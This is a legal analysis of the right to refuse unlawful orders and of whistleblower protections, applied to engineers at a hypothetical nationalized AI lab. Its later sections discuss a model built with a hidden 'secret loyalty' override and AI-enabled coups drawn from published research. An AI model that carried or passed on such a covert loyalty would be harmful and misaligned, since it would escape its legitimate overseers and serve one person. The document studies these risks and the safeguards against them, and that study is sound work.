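The right to refuse an unlawful order is an exception to an older principle that lawyers call "obey now, grieve later", under which an employee carries out an order first and challenges it afterward. Federal Times' *Do you have to obey now grieve later* (2019) defines insubordination as willfully refusing an authorized order that the superior was "entitled to have obeyed". The principle also applies to civilians under military supervisors. In *Nikolaou v. Department of the Navy* (1988), the Federal Circuit told a civilian Navy employee that he had to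 follow his military supervisor's orders even though military law did not apply to him.

Congress created the right to refuse in the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, but the provision originally mentioned only orders to violate "a law". That wording mattered in the case of Timothy Rainey of the State Department, who helped oversee a contract for a military training program in Africa. His supervisor told him to have the contractor rehire a subcontractor it had dismissed. Rainey refused because he believed the Federal Acquisition Regulation barred him from interfering in the contractor's personnel decisions, and his supervisor took away his contract duties.

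While Rainey's case was being heard, the Supreme Court decided that "law" in a neighboring provision of the Act meant only a statute. The Federal Circuit applied the same meaning to the right to refuse in *Rainey v. Merit Sys. Protection Bd* (2016). Rainey had cited a regulation, so he lost. The judges acknowledged that his policy arguments had some force and said that Congress could extend the provision. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in *Rainey v. Merit Sys. Prot. Bd* (2016).

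The ruling was awkward for staff who manage contracts, because most of the rules they work under are regulations. In a House debate, a supporter of changing the provision said that employees now had to choose between their superiors' orders and their agency's rules (Congressional Record, 2017). Congress responded with the *Follow the Rules Act* (2017), which became law on 14 June 2017 and inserted "rule, or regulation" after "law" in the provision.

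In Rainey's case, the court decided only that the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, had no power to consider his claim. Nobody ruled on whether the order broke the regulation or whether his supervisor had retaliated. *Follow the Rules Act* (2017), the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' report on the Senate's version of the bill, incorrectly states that the court found the agency's actions justified.

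A federal employee must also prove that the refusal led to the punishment. An administrative judge rejected a claim by an employee named Standley because he had produced no evidence that his agency had retaliated against him for refusing to violate a 2008 defense act (Federal Circuit, 2017).

Few employees seem to use the right. Brookings' *The third option for federal employees faced with illegal orders* (2025) attributes this mainly to money, since many employees can't afford to go months without pay while they wait for reinstatement. It adds that many employees, and even some of their lawyers, don't know about the provision. These explanations come from interviews and conversations, not a survey. The article's example of an official who refused is Brian Driscoll, who as acting director of the FBI would not fire agents who had investigated the January 6 rioters. His case is a poor illustration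 of the provision, which excludes the FBI.

### Refusing to take part in fraud

Ruiz may have a claim under the False Claims Act even though section 4701 doesn't help her. Since 2009 the Act has protected "other efforts to stop" false claims on the government, as well as steps toward a lawsuit. The Employment Law Group says this protection includes refusing to take part in conduct the employee believes is fraudulent. If the Air Force pays for each guidance unit that passes its test, changing a fail to a pass would help the company collect money it had not earned.

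An employee who refuses to report a false result but doesn't say why may have trouble proving retaliation under the False Claims Act, because courts generally require her to show that the employer knew about her protected activity. A manager who sees only an unfinished report may think she is slow or stubborn. An email explaining that the false result would make the company's invoice false would give the employer that knowledge. She could send it to her own supervisor, because the Act doesn't list who must receive such a report.

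A contractor employee would not need to plan a lawsuit or mention the False Claims Act. In *Huang v. UVA*, one of the first cases tried under the Act's 2009 wording, the judge told the jury that Huang did not have to know the Act existed. He had to show that he had opposed false claims and that his actions could reasonably have led to a case under the Act. The jury awarded him more than $819,000.

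However, the refusal must concern the government's money or property. If the supervisor had ordered Ruiz to ignore a security rule that had no effect on what the Air Force paid, her claim would probably fail, as Marseilles Jefferson's did.

### Refusing unsafe or illegal nuclear work

Under 42 U.S.C. 5851, an employer may not punish a nuclear worker for refusing to engage in a practice that the Atomic Energy Act or the Energy Reorganization Act makes unlawful, if the worker has already told the employer about the alleged illegality. The section covers companies licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, their contractors, and many Energy Department contractors, including those that the department indemnifies against nuclear accidents, but not contractors in the Navy's nuclear propulsion program.

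An employee has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. If the department has not issued a final decision within a year, and she did not cause the delay, she can take the case to federal court. The employer must rebut a good claim with clear and convincing evidence, as under section 4701.

The Energy Department has a separate program for its contractors' employees in 10 CFR Part 708. It protects a worker who refuses a task because she believes that it would violate a federal health or safety law, or because it gives her a reasonable fear of serious injury to herself or others. The worker must meet two conditions:

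- She asked the employer to correct the violation or remove the danger before she refused, and the employer would not.
- Within 30 days of refusing, she reported the problem and her reasons to her employer, a higher-tier contractor, a member of Congress, an Energy Department official or another official who oversees the site.

For example, a technician at a weapons laboratory might be ordered to open a waste container in a room with broken ventilation. She asks her supervisor to have it repaired, he says there is no time, and she refuses the job on 1 March 2027. She must make her report by 31 March. If the laboratory punishes her, she has 90 days to file a complaint with the department, which can order reinstatement and back pay.

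Part 708 would not help a bookkeeper at the same laboratory who refuses to alter an invoice. It protects employees who report fraud, but its refusal clause covers only safety. Part 708 is also less secure than section 5851 because the Energy Department can revise or withdraw the regulation without an act of Congress, so employees would need to check the current text before relying on it.

### State claims for wrongful discharge

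Sections 4701 and 4712 leave in place the claims that many states allow over a dismissal for refusing to commit an illegal act.

California's leading case is *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield Co.* (1980). Gordon Tameny said the oil company had fired him after 15 years because he would not join an illegal scheme to fix gasoline prices. The state's Supreme Court held that he could sue for wrongful discharge as a tort, not just as a breach of contract. A jury can therefore award punitive damages, which section 4701 rarely allows.

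The same court later applied the principle to an aircraft parts maker in *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co.* (1998). An inspector said the company had fired him for objecting when it shipped parts that had failed inspection. The court accepted federal aviation safety regulations as a basis for his claim. Ruiz's situation is similar, and she could also rely on section 1102.5(c) of California's Labor Code, which bans retaliation for refusing to take part in a violation of a state or federal statute or regulation.

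Texas offers much less protection. In *Sabine Pilot Service, Inc. v. Hauck* (1985), a deckhand said that his employer had fired him for refusing to pump oily bilge water into the sea. The Texas Supreme Court let him sue but limited the claim to employees fired solely for refusing to commit an illegal act that carries criminal penalties. If the company had fired Ruiz partly for missing two deadlines, she would lose.

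Cole's federal and Texas claims also conflict. Section 4701 requires him to show that his email to the inspector general contributed to the firing, while *Sabine Pilot* requires him to show that his refusal was the only reason for it. He can plead both claims, but a jury that accepts one should reject the other. In 1990, the Texas Supreme Court also declined to extend *Sabine Pilot* to a private employee who had reported wrongdoing without being told to join in it. Texas common law therefore protects employees who refuse to break the law but not those who report wrongdoing, while section 4701 protects only reporting.

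### Why state claims can fail on federal land

Ruiz might lose even a strong California claim if she worked on an Air Force base. The Constitution gives Congress exclusive power to legislate for federal enclaves, which are lands the federal government acquires, with the state's consent, for forts, arsenals and similar purposes. State law in force when the state gave up its authority generally still applies there, unless it conflicts with federal law. Later state law applies only if Congress adopts it or the state kept the power to make it.

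California's courts first recognized the *Tameny* claim in 1980, and many bases are older than that. If the state gave up authority over Ruiz's base in 1942, her employer can argue that the claim does not apply there. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for several western states, accepted this kind of argument in *Allison v. Boeing Laser Technical Services* (2012). It held that Allison, who worked for a contractor at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico, could not bring state employment claims that New Mexico's courts had developed after the state ceded the land.

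The doctrine's constitutional purpose is to keep states from interfering with federal installations. But it makes an employee's rights depend on the date of a land transfer she probably doesn't know about. A colleague at the company's office outside the installation may still have the state claim that she lost.

Not all federal land is an enclave, because the government often owns land without taking over the state's authority. Since 1940 it has had to accept that authority formally, so an employee's lawyer would look for the cession documents. The enclave doctrine doesn't affect federal rights, so Cole could still use section 4701 on the base. Ruiz has no such claim, and she could have no remedy at all unless she told the company why she was refusing.

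### Soldiers and civilian contractors

A contractor's engineer has very different duties from a soldier who refuses an illegal order, though people sometimes compare the two. A soldier who disobeys a lawful order commits a crime under military law. Courts-martial presume that an order is lawful, so a soldier who disobeys because of his own doubts takes a serious risk. The presumption doesn't apply to a plainly illegal order, such as an order to shoot prisoners. A soldier who obeys such an order can't use it as a defense, because any person of ordinary sense would know it was unlawful. The Army convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering civilians at My Lai in Vietnam although he said he had been following orders.

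Ruiz commits no crime by disobeying her supervisor, and unlike a soldier, she can usually resign. But she has no general right to keep her job if she refuses. If she enters the false result, prosecutors could charge her with making a false statement to the government, and an employer's order is rarely a defense.

Resigning may weaken an employee's legal position. A court can treat a resignation as a dismissal if the employer made conditions so intolerable that a reasonable person would have left. But the company will argue that she left before anyone punished her. If she can wait, she is usually better off refusing in writing and making the company decide how to respond.

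Contractors who work with troops abroad are a partial exception, because military law can apply to civilians who accompany the armed forces in the field during a declared war or a contingency operation. Even then, they normally take instructions from their company rather than from a commander.

### Employees who are reasonable but wrong

In the example so far, the order was clearly illegal. Suppose instead that the supervisor tells Ruiz to send the Air Force only the second of two test results. Her copy of the contract requires both, so she refuses and explains why by email. But the Air Force had agreed to change that requirement a month earlier, and nobody had shown her the change. The order was therefore lawful, although Ruiz reasonably believed it wasn't.

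| Law | Protection for a reasonable but mistaken refusal |
|---|---|
| Sections 4701 and 4712 | None, though they protect a reasonable but mistaken report |
| 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(9)(D), for federal employees | Probably none |
| False Claims Act | Generally yes, if the employer knew she was trying to stop a fraud |
| 42 U.S.C. 5851, for nuclear work | Unclear from the wording |
| 10 CFR Part 708, for Energy Department contractors | Yes, on health and safety, if she met the conditions |
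| California Labor Code, section 1102.5(c) | None |
| *Sabine Pilot* in Texas | Probably none |

The federal employees' provision covers an order that "would require" a violation, which most naturally means an actual violation. The Senate committee wrote in 2017 that employees should also be protected when they reasonably believe an order would break a rule, and that the Follow the Rules Act would ensure this. But the words Congress added do not mention belief. Judges who read the provision as closely as the Federal Circuit did in *Rainey* may not extend it to reasonable belief on the strength of a committee report.

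In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), a California appeals court held that under the state's Labor Code, an employee who refuses to take part in an activity must show that it would actually have broken the law. Section 5851 is less clear, because it covers practices that the nuclear statutes make "unlawful" but requires the employee to identify only an "alleged" illegality.

Managers have long objected that a right to refuse orders lets employees who misunderstand the law obstruct lawful work. When Congress was considering the 1989 Act, the president of the Senior Executives Association said that employees should obey and "challenge the order later", except in life-threatening situations. The Federal Managers Association also opposed a general right. Congress adopted a compromise, which it described as a balance between law-abiding government and the desire to prevent insubordination.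 The managers' concern is valid for defense contracts. If Ruiz is the only engineer who can certify the guidance unit and she refuses a lawful order by mistake, she could delay a test flight that dozens of people have prepared.

Congress can limit that risk by protecting refusal only when the order would actually require a violation, so that an employee who dislikes a policy or misreads a contract gets no protection. A right to refuse would stop the company from punishing Ruiz, but the company could still ask a lawyer to show her the amendment or give the task to Cole.

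The Congressional Budget Office expected few new cases when Congress extended federal employees' right to refuse unlawful orders to cover orders that would violate regulations. It estimated that even a 20 percent rise in whistleblower cases, which it thought unlikely, would cost less than $500,000 a year. That estimate covers only the cost of hearings and leaves out the cost of any work delayed by mistaken refusals.

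The strict standard also discourages employees who are right from refusing. Ruiz has to decide by Friday, perhaps without a lawyer, while a court may need years to decide whether the order was legal. If she will lose everything for an honest mistake, her safest course is to obey any order that is not obviously criminal. But "obey now, grieve later" works badly for a false test result, because winning a grievance can't undo a missile failure that has already happened.

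The nuclear rules suggest a better compromise. A statute could protect a reasonable refusal if the employee first tells the employer what she thinks is illegal and gives it a chance to respond. Ruiz would then have seen the amendment before anyone lost a day's work. If she still refused after reading it, her belief that the order was illegal would no longer be reasonable.

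## Which protections would staff of a nationalized AI lab have?

The US government has not nationalized any frontier AI lab (a company that builds the most capable AI models), but it buys from these labs, has threatened to compel one of them, and may buy shares in some. If it took control of a lab, the staff's whistleblower rights would depend on the legal form of the takeover. An engineer fired for whistleblowing could take her case to a jury under one form but might have no federal claim under another.

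### Proposals for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have a project to build superhuman AI. He thought startups could not keep the technology from foreign spies. He did not expect officials to simply seize the companies. He suggested that the labs might work with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or enter a joint venture with the government, and that a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

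In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud computing and data center companies. Under that plan most of the staff would probably remain company employees.

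Nationalization was still a proposal in late 2026. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argued on 30 October that oligarchs should not control what he called a weapon of mass destruction. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes the opposing view and describes calls for central management or state ownership as a recurring reaction to new technology.

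When TIME asked President Trump about investing in OpenAI and Anthropic, a smaller step than nationalizing them, he answered "I might," according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. He cited the government's deal with Intel, in which it paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 percent of the company and got no board seat. A similar stake would probably not affect whistleblower rights, because buying shares in a company is different from awarding it a contract.

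### What the government and the labs do now

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards worth up to $200 million each. The Pentagon announced OpenAI's award as an "other transaction agreement", and Anthropic used the same term for its own, though most news reports, including KIOS's *Hegseth threatens to blacklist Anthropic over 'woke AI' concerns* (2026), call the awards contracts. An other transaction agreement is a deal for research or prototypes outside the ordinary purchasing rules, and section 4701 may not cover it.

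Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon broke down in early 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, the dispute began because the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set Anthropic a deadline. A defense official quoted in Copp and Duncan's *Hegseth threatens to force AI firm to share tech, escalating Anthropic standoff* said Hegseth would invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplying the military, if the company missed it.

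Hegseth instead declared the company a supply chain risk, which lets the department keep its products out of defense contracts. He made the formal determination on 3 March under two laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

A federal judge in California struck down the use of one law in August, but the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the use of the other on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the appeals judges tied the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term, not to its public advocacy on AI safety. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that on 18 November the government opposed a rehearing by the full court. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive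 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to grant a rehearing.

The ruling gives labs a reason not to support their employees, since a lab that backs an engineer's refusal may lose its defense work.

In October 2026 the White House created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force is led by Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and answers to the President and his chief of staff. Its other leaders include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

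*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. Michael is to build a system for labs to warn the government of breaches and other incidents. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. *Who is Jay Clayton?* (Financial Express) reports that the Force will not be a research laboratory, so Clayton's role in it does not turn the labs into intelligence contractors.

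The government also tests some models by voluntary agreement, through a small center in the Commerce Department. The center has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and the government recently asked its officials to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). By early December several lab leaders were asking for binding rules, but no new law had followed, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article.

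### One order under six legal forms

Suppose the government takes charge of a lab's work in early 2027. Shah, an engineer, trains the lab's strongest model, which will help plan military operations. A senior official at the agency overseeing the project wants the model to obey his private instructions over everyone else's, and he wants this left out of the documentation. Shah's manager passes the order on to her. She writes to the agency's inspector general on Monday, refuses the work on Tuesday, and loses her job on Friday.

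No court has ruled on a case like hers, because no such lab exists. The entries in this table are inferences from the wording of the statutes.

| Legal form | Main statute | Who can receive her report | What she can win | Right to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contract | 10 U.S.C. 4701 | The seven kinds of recipient in that section, including Congress and inspectors general | Her job, back pay and uncapped distress damages, with a jury trial if needed | None |
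| Contract with an intelligence element | 50 U.S.C. 3234, if it covers that element | Certain supervisors, inspectors general, the Director of National Intelligence, the intelligence committees | Whatever the President's procedures allow; no clear right to sue | None |
| Energy Department laboratory contract | 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Nearly the same as under section 4701 | The same as under section 4701 | Health and safety only, under a department rule |
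| Other transaction agreement, compelled order or voluntary arrangement | Section 4701 or 4712 if it counts as a contract; otherwise neither | The same recipients, if a statute applies | The same remedies, if a statute applies | None |
| Federal employment | Whistleblower Protection Act | Almost anyone if the information is unclassified; a short list if it is classified | Her job, back pay and damages, without a jury | Yes, if the order would break a law, rule or regulation |
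| Project later designated an intelligence element | Section 4701 or 4712 before the designation; at most section 3234 after it | Depends on the date of her report | Depends on the date of her report | None for contractor staff |

All four statutes in the table list inspectors general as recipients, so Shah chose well without having to know which statute covered her. Michael's planned incident system would have been riskier because it is meant for reports by companies, and section 4701 covers a report to a Pentagon employee only if that person is responsible for overseeing or managing the contract. A tester at the Commerce Department's center probably wouldn't qualify as a recipient under section 4712 either, since testing a model is not managing a contract.

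The official may also be able to remove Shah without the lab's help. A government project on such a model would almost certainly be classified, so she would need a clearance, which the agency could revoke. Section 3341(j) forbids revoking a clearance in retaliation but does not let her sue if that happens, and under *Egan* a judge would be reluctant to examine the agency's motive.

### Pentagon and Energy Department contracts

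A Pentagon contract would give Shah the strongest remedy. After the inspector general investigates, the Secretary of Defense decides whether to grant her relief. If he denies it or does nothing, she can still take the lab to court. Access to court matters more to her than to an engineer who reports overbilling, because the Secretary may be the official she has accused of wanting the hidden control.

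Like the missile maker in Cole's case, the lab would argue that it fired her for the refusal. That defense would require it to tell a jury that it fires engineers who won't build secret access into a military system. The government could also claim the state secrets privilege over the details of the model, which might end the case before it reached a jury.

The lab could have another defense if a government official ordered the reprisal. Both contractor statutes excuse a reprisal that an official ordered through a non-discretionary directive within his authority, but they differ on which officials qualify. Section 4701 mentions only officials of the Defense Department and NASA, while section 4712 covers any "executive branch official". If Clayton ordered a Pentagon contractor to fire Shah, the exception would not excuse the lab, at least on its wording. An order from Michael could excuse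 it if a law or the contract gave him the power to have her fired. At an Energy Department laboratory, a qualifying order from either man could excuse the lab.

The Energy Department's nuclear-weapons laboratories are the closest existing match to what the commission proposed, since private companies run them. Shah would have almost the same rights there as under a Pentagon contract. The main additional risk is that her work could serve the department's own intelligence element. Suppose that element pays the laboratory to study Chinese AI models, and Shah finds the hidden control while using the American model for that study. Section 4712 would not protect her report, because she made the discovery while providing services to an intelligence element.

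The department's safety rule might protect her refusal if the model ran physical equipment, because she could argue that a secret override gave her a reasonable fear of serious injury to someone. This argument looks weak for a model that only drafts plans. She would also have to meet the rule's conditions about asking for a correction and reporting the problem.

### Intelligence contracts and later designations

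If the NSA runs the project, section 3234 covers Shah's report. In one respect it does so more securely than section 4701, because under section 3234 an abuse of authority does not have to relate to a contract. Her remedy, however, is much weaker. The President is responsible for enforcing the section, so a President who approved of the hidden control would also be in charge of the procedure for undoing her dismissal.

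Clayton's two positions create another conflict. As Director of National Intelligence, he can receive disclosures, and he forwards some urgent concerns to Congress and hears the last mandatory appeal over a revoked clearance. As head of the Force, he helps shape the government's relations with the labs. If Shah's complaint were about an order from him or his staff, part of her case would go through his office, as happened with the complaint about his predecessor, Tulsi Gabbard. Shah could still report to an inspector general or a member of an intelligence committee.

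A project that began under a Pentagon contract could also move into the intelligence category if the President designated the office that oversees it. Section 4701 would probably still protect a report that Shah had already made, but probably not one that a colleague made about the same control after the designation.

The colleague might not gain the protection of section 3234 in exchange. That section covers a newly designated office only if the President has also determined that the office's principal function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, which would be an odd description of an office that builds general-purpose AI. The colleague could therefore fall outside both statutes, even if nobody intended it.

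Federal employees have a protection against this kind of change that the contractor statutes lack. The President can exclude an agency or unit from the Whistleblower Protection Act because its main work is intelligence, but section 2302 of title 5 requires him to make that determination before the disputed personnel action, such as a dismissal.

### Agreements that may not be contracts

Labs and the Pentagon already use other transaction agreements, so whether these count as contracts is the least hypothetical question in the comparison. Section 4701 defines a contract as "a contract awarded by the head of an agency", which does not settle which agreements qualify.

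The lab's best argument is that a company is neither a contractor nor a grantee if its only agreement with the Pentagon was made under 10 U.S.C. 4021. That statute authorizes "transactions (other than contracts, cooperative agreements, and grants)", and prototype agreements rest on the same authority.

Shah could reply that section 4021 only distinguishes these agreements from ordinary government purchases. Under general law, a contract is an enforceable exchange of promises, and her lab has promised to build a prototype in return for money. Congress wrote "procurement contract" in other statutes when it meant something narrower, but it did not use that phrase in section 4701. A judge might also doubt that Congress meant an engineer to lose protection because the Pentagon chose a more flexible form of agreement.

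The lab has the stronger argument, because sections 4021 and 4701 belong to the same title of the U.S. Code and judges normally give a word the same meaning throughout a title. Still, Shah may have ways around the problem:

- If her lab also holds an ordinary Pentagon contract, even for office software, she is a contractor's employee. She can then report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, which needs no link to any contract.
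- If the lab supplies its model through a larger company that holds an ordinary contract, she may be a subcontractor's employee.
- If the prototype succeeds and the Pentagon orders the finished system under an ordinary contract, section 4701 covers that contract.
- Section 4712 does not define "contract", and its text is not limited to civilian agencies. She could plead it as a fallback, although the Federal Acquisition Regulation assigns Pentagon contractors to section 4701.

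The False Claims Act could help too, since it depends on government money and not on the type of agreement. Suppose the lab bills the Pentagon for a model that it has certified as free of undisclosed functions. Shah may be protected from retaliation if she tries to stop that bill. The lab could answer that it deceived nobody, because a senior official knew about the control and had asked for it. She would reply that what he knew privately is different from what the officials who approve payment knew.

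The Pentagon could remove much of the doubt by writing a ban on reprisals into each agreement. The clause would bind the lab, though it probably couldn't give Shah section 4701's right to a federal jury trial.

The Defense Production Act lets the President require companies to put certain government contracts and orders first. If officials used it to make a lab sell access to its model at a price, the result would look like a contract, although a sale the lab had resisted is not naturally described as "awarded". If they used it only to strip safety limits from a model or change the company's terms, there might be no new contract, and Shah would have to rely on an existing one for protection.

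The government may never be able to use the Act in that way. The Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) quotes Joel Dodge, an industrial policy specialist, who said the government had never used the Act to force a company to make a product the company considered unsafe. Jerry McGinn of the Center for Strategic and International Studies expressed similar doubts to Copp and Duncan.

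Voluntary arrangements give staff the least federal protection. If a lab lets officials test or steer its models without payment or any binding agreement, neither contractor statute applies to that work. An engineer at a lab with no other federal contract or grant would have to rely on state law or on statutes written for AI workers. Staff could also lose protection if their lab is excluded from defense work, because they can't use section 4701 for problems that arise after its last Pentagon contract ends.

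### Federal employment

If the government hired the lab's researchers as civil servants, Shah would gain a general right to refuse an illegal order, which no contractor arrangement offers. She would also be protected when reporting any abuse of authority, whether or not it related to a contract. If the information was unclassified and no statute barred its release, she could take it to a newspaper. She could disclose classified information only to a few recipients, mainly an inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel and, with restrictions, Congress.

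Staff of a government corporation might have the same protection. Section 2302 excludes these corporations from many civil service rules but keeps the whistleblower protections and the right to refuse unlawful orders. However, staff would have to count as federal employees, and Congress could write different rules into the corporation's charter.

A civil servant's case goes to the Special Counsel or the Merit Systems Protection Board and then to a federal appeals court, but never to a jury. The President appoints the Special Counsel and the Board's members, and in 2025 he fired the Special Counsel and one Board member. Shah might therefore have more rights as a civil servant than as a contractor's employee, but a less independent first hearing than a court would provide.

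Section 2302 also lets the President exclude a position from the Act if he determines that "conditions of good administration" make this necessary, and it leaves out certain policy-making jobs. A President who wanted compliant staff could use these exclusions before any dispute arose.

### Is hidden control wrongdoing under the statutes?

Every form in the table depends on whether Shah reported a protected subject. No federal law plainly prohibits an official from having secret control over an AI model, so she has to fit the order into a more general category.

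A violation of law would be her safest category, and the secrecy of the order helps her case more than the control does. It is a crime to conceal a material fact from the government by a trick or scheme. If the contract requires the lab to document how the model behaves, leaving out the override could break that law and would clearly relate to the contract. Her disclosure would therefore be safer if it covered the false documentation as well as the override.

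The official's rank matters too. By statute, the military chain of command runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense and then to the combatant commanders, unless the President directs otherwise. An undersecretary who secretly gained control of a model that directs operations would arguably bypass that chain. That argument would fail if the President wanted control for himself, because he is at the top of the chain and can change it.

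The order best fits the category of abuse of authority, if she can show that it was arbitrary and inconsistent with the department's mission or the contract. A model that secretly obeys one man is hard to reconcile with a contract for a model that obeys its assigned commanders.

Shah could also cite the law the Pentagon used against Anthropic. According to Mondaq, the law defines supply chain risk to include the danger that "any person" may sabotage a product or introduce unwanted functionality. The law lets agencies exclude suppliers but does not forbid hidden controls as such, so citing it would not prove a violation. It would, however, help her argue that a secret override conflicts with the department's mission. The court accepted that a model that might refuse to cooperate during an operation is a reasonable security concern, and a model that might obey the wrong person seems at least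 as dangerous.

The official could answer that the override is an emergency brake, that only a few people can know about it because an enemy would otherwise look for it, and that the department's lawyers approved it. If he can show a written reason and an approval, the order looks less arbitrary. Shah needs only a reasonable belief, so facts she could not have known should not defeat her claim. But her case would be weaker if her manager had shown her the approval before she wrote to the inspector general.

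She could also report a danger to public safety, if she can be specific. "Someone could misuse this model" is probably too vague, but "This model can release weapons on a private instruction that its commanders cannot see" describes a particular danger. Karen Fuerst's problem, that she reported before anything had gone wrong, is also smaller here because the official has already given the order.

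The right to refuse orders is narrower than the right to report wrongdoing. Even as a civil servant, Shah might have no right to refuse an order that was only an abuse of authority, because it may not break any rule. An agency could protect its staff with a short regulation that forbids undisclosed control over government AI systems, but the next administration could repeal it.

### Staff as a check on a seizure of power

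*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that people who try to seize power illegally have usually needed many others to cooperate, which is why one engineer's refusal matters. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and civil servants can refuse to carry out decrees. Advanced AI could do much of their work, so a small group might succeed without persuading them.

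Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three main dangers: leaders could openly build AI systems that are loyal only to them, someone could give a system a secret loyalty that others can't easily detect, or a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Shah's order is an example of a secret loyalty. A model with such a loyalty could pass it on to successors it helped to build.

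Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that human soldiers can disobey unconstitutional orders but that fully autonomous weapons may not offer the same protection (Brown 2026, *Pentagon to Anthropic*). In an essay quoted by KIOS, he worried about too few "fingers on the button", meaning a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

If this argument is right, the engineers who train and test the models take over part of the role that soldiers and officials used to have. They may be the only people able to detect a secret loyalty before a model is in use. But the argument is a forecast, and nobody has shown that an AI system could replace a whole army or civil service. Legal protection also would not necessarily change whether engineers speak up, since some would do so anyway and others would still stay silent because they feared for their careers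 or agreed with the official.

### Secrecy and automation

One objection to wider protection is that such a project needs extreme secrecy. Foreign governments would want the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) because anyone who stole them could run a copy of the model. Each additional office that receives information about the project gives spies another target. A detailed report on Shah's override could show an enemy how to use it.

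The objection is strong against disclosure to the press, which none of the statutes protects if the information is classified. It is weaker against a report to an inspector general with cleared staff. Shah can describe the order in a few sentences, without sending the weights or the code, and let investigators examine the model at the secure site. An official can also use secrecy to hide misconduct, by restricting the project so tightly that investigators cannot get in. The intelligence community's inspector general already reports delays in getting information from agencies.

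If outside inspectors worked inside the project, secrets would travel to fewer places. Amodei proposed on 30 November that Congress consider embedding evaluators at AI labs, according to Ya Libnan. But an evaluator from a private organization would not be a listed recipient under section 4701 unless the lab had also made that person responsible for dealing with misconduct. Congress would have to add evaluators to the list to protect staff who report to them.

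The other objection is that employment rights will matter less as AI does more of the work. If an official can ask an AI system to build the override, no engineer has to receive the order, and there may be nobody to protect. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect secret loyalties to become easier to create as AI takes over AI research, because fewer people will be able to notice them. Their proposed safeguards go well beyond employment law and include rules against AI systems helping with coups, tests for secret loyalties, and access to powerful systems for more than one group.

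This is a good reason not to rely on whistleblowers alone, but people at the labs know things that outsiders do not. Ya Libnan reports that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. This reported opinion doesn't prove the models are dangerous, but it does show that staff form judgments about models the public has never seen. Their rights may also matter most in the next few years, because a loyalty built into a model now could persist in later models that no person trains directly.

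Automation would also make whistleblowers among the remaining employees easier to identify. A report to an inspector general may stay anonymous when 300 engineers can inspect a model's training records, but if only six can, the official accused in it will have a short list of suspects, and the law's confidentiality rules will do little to hide who made the report.

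## Would AI whistleblower laws and pending bills close the gaps?

Shah, the AI engineer who reported the hidden control and then refused to build it, could lose her case for five reasons. Her project might count as intelligence work. The law might protect her report but not her refusal. The lab might argue that an official ordered it to fire her. The agency might revoke her clearance, and courts would be reluctant to ask why. Or the control might be dangerous but legal. A bill close to passing Congress deals with some of these gaps. State laws in California and New York and a separate federal bill on AI companies deal with others.

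### Where the contractor bill stands

The Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act would amend sections 4701 and 4712. The Senate and the House have each passed a version, and the two differ on intelligence work. Neither was law as of 1 December 2026.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | Representatives Robert Garcia and James Comer introduce H.R. 5578 |
| 29 April 2026 | The Senate passes S. 874, an earlier version |
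| 21 May 2026 | The Senate passes S. 4631 |
| 20 July 2026 | The House passes H.R. 5578 |
| 30 November 2026 | The House debates S. 4631 with an amendment and postpones the vote |

The Senate passed S. 4631 by unanimous consent, according to the floor record on congress.wiki (2026). Any senator could have blocked this by objecting. The House passed H.R. 5578 by voice vote, according to House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Member Robert Garcia and Chairman James Comer Pass Bipartisan Bill* (2026). National Whistleblower Center's *House Passes Strong Whistleblower Protections for Government Contractors* (2026) calls the vote unanimous, but a voice vote produces no tally to confirm that.

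The November postponement is not a sign of opposition. Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026) reports that after the chair declared the ayes had won on a voice vote, Representative Glenn Grothman, who had brought the bill to the floor, objected that too few members were present. Members often use this objection to get a recorded vote. The Congressional Record (2026) shows another Republican doing the same on 20 July with a different bill he was managing.

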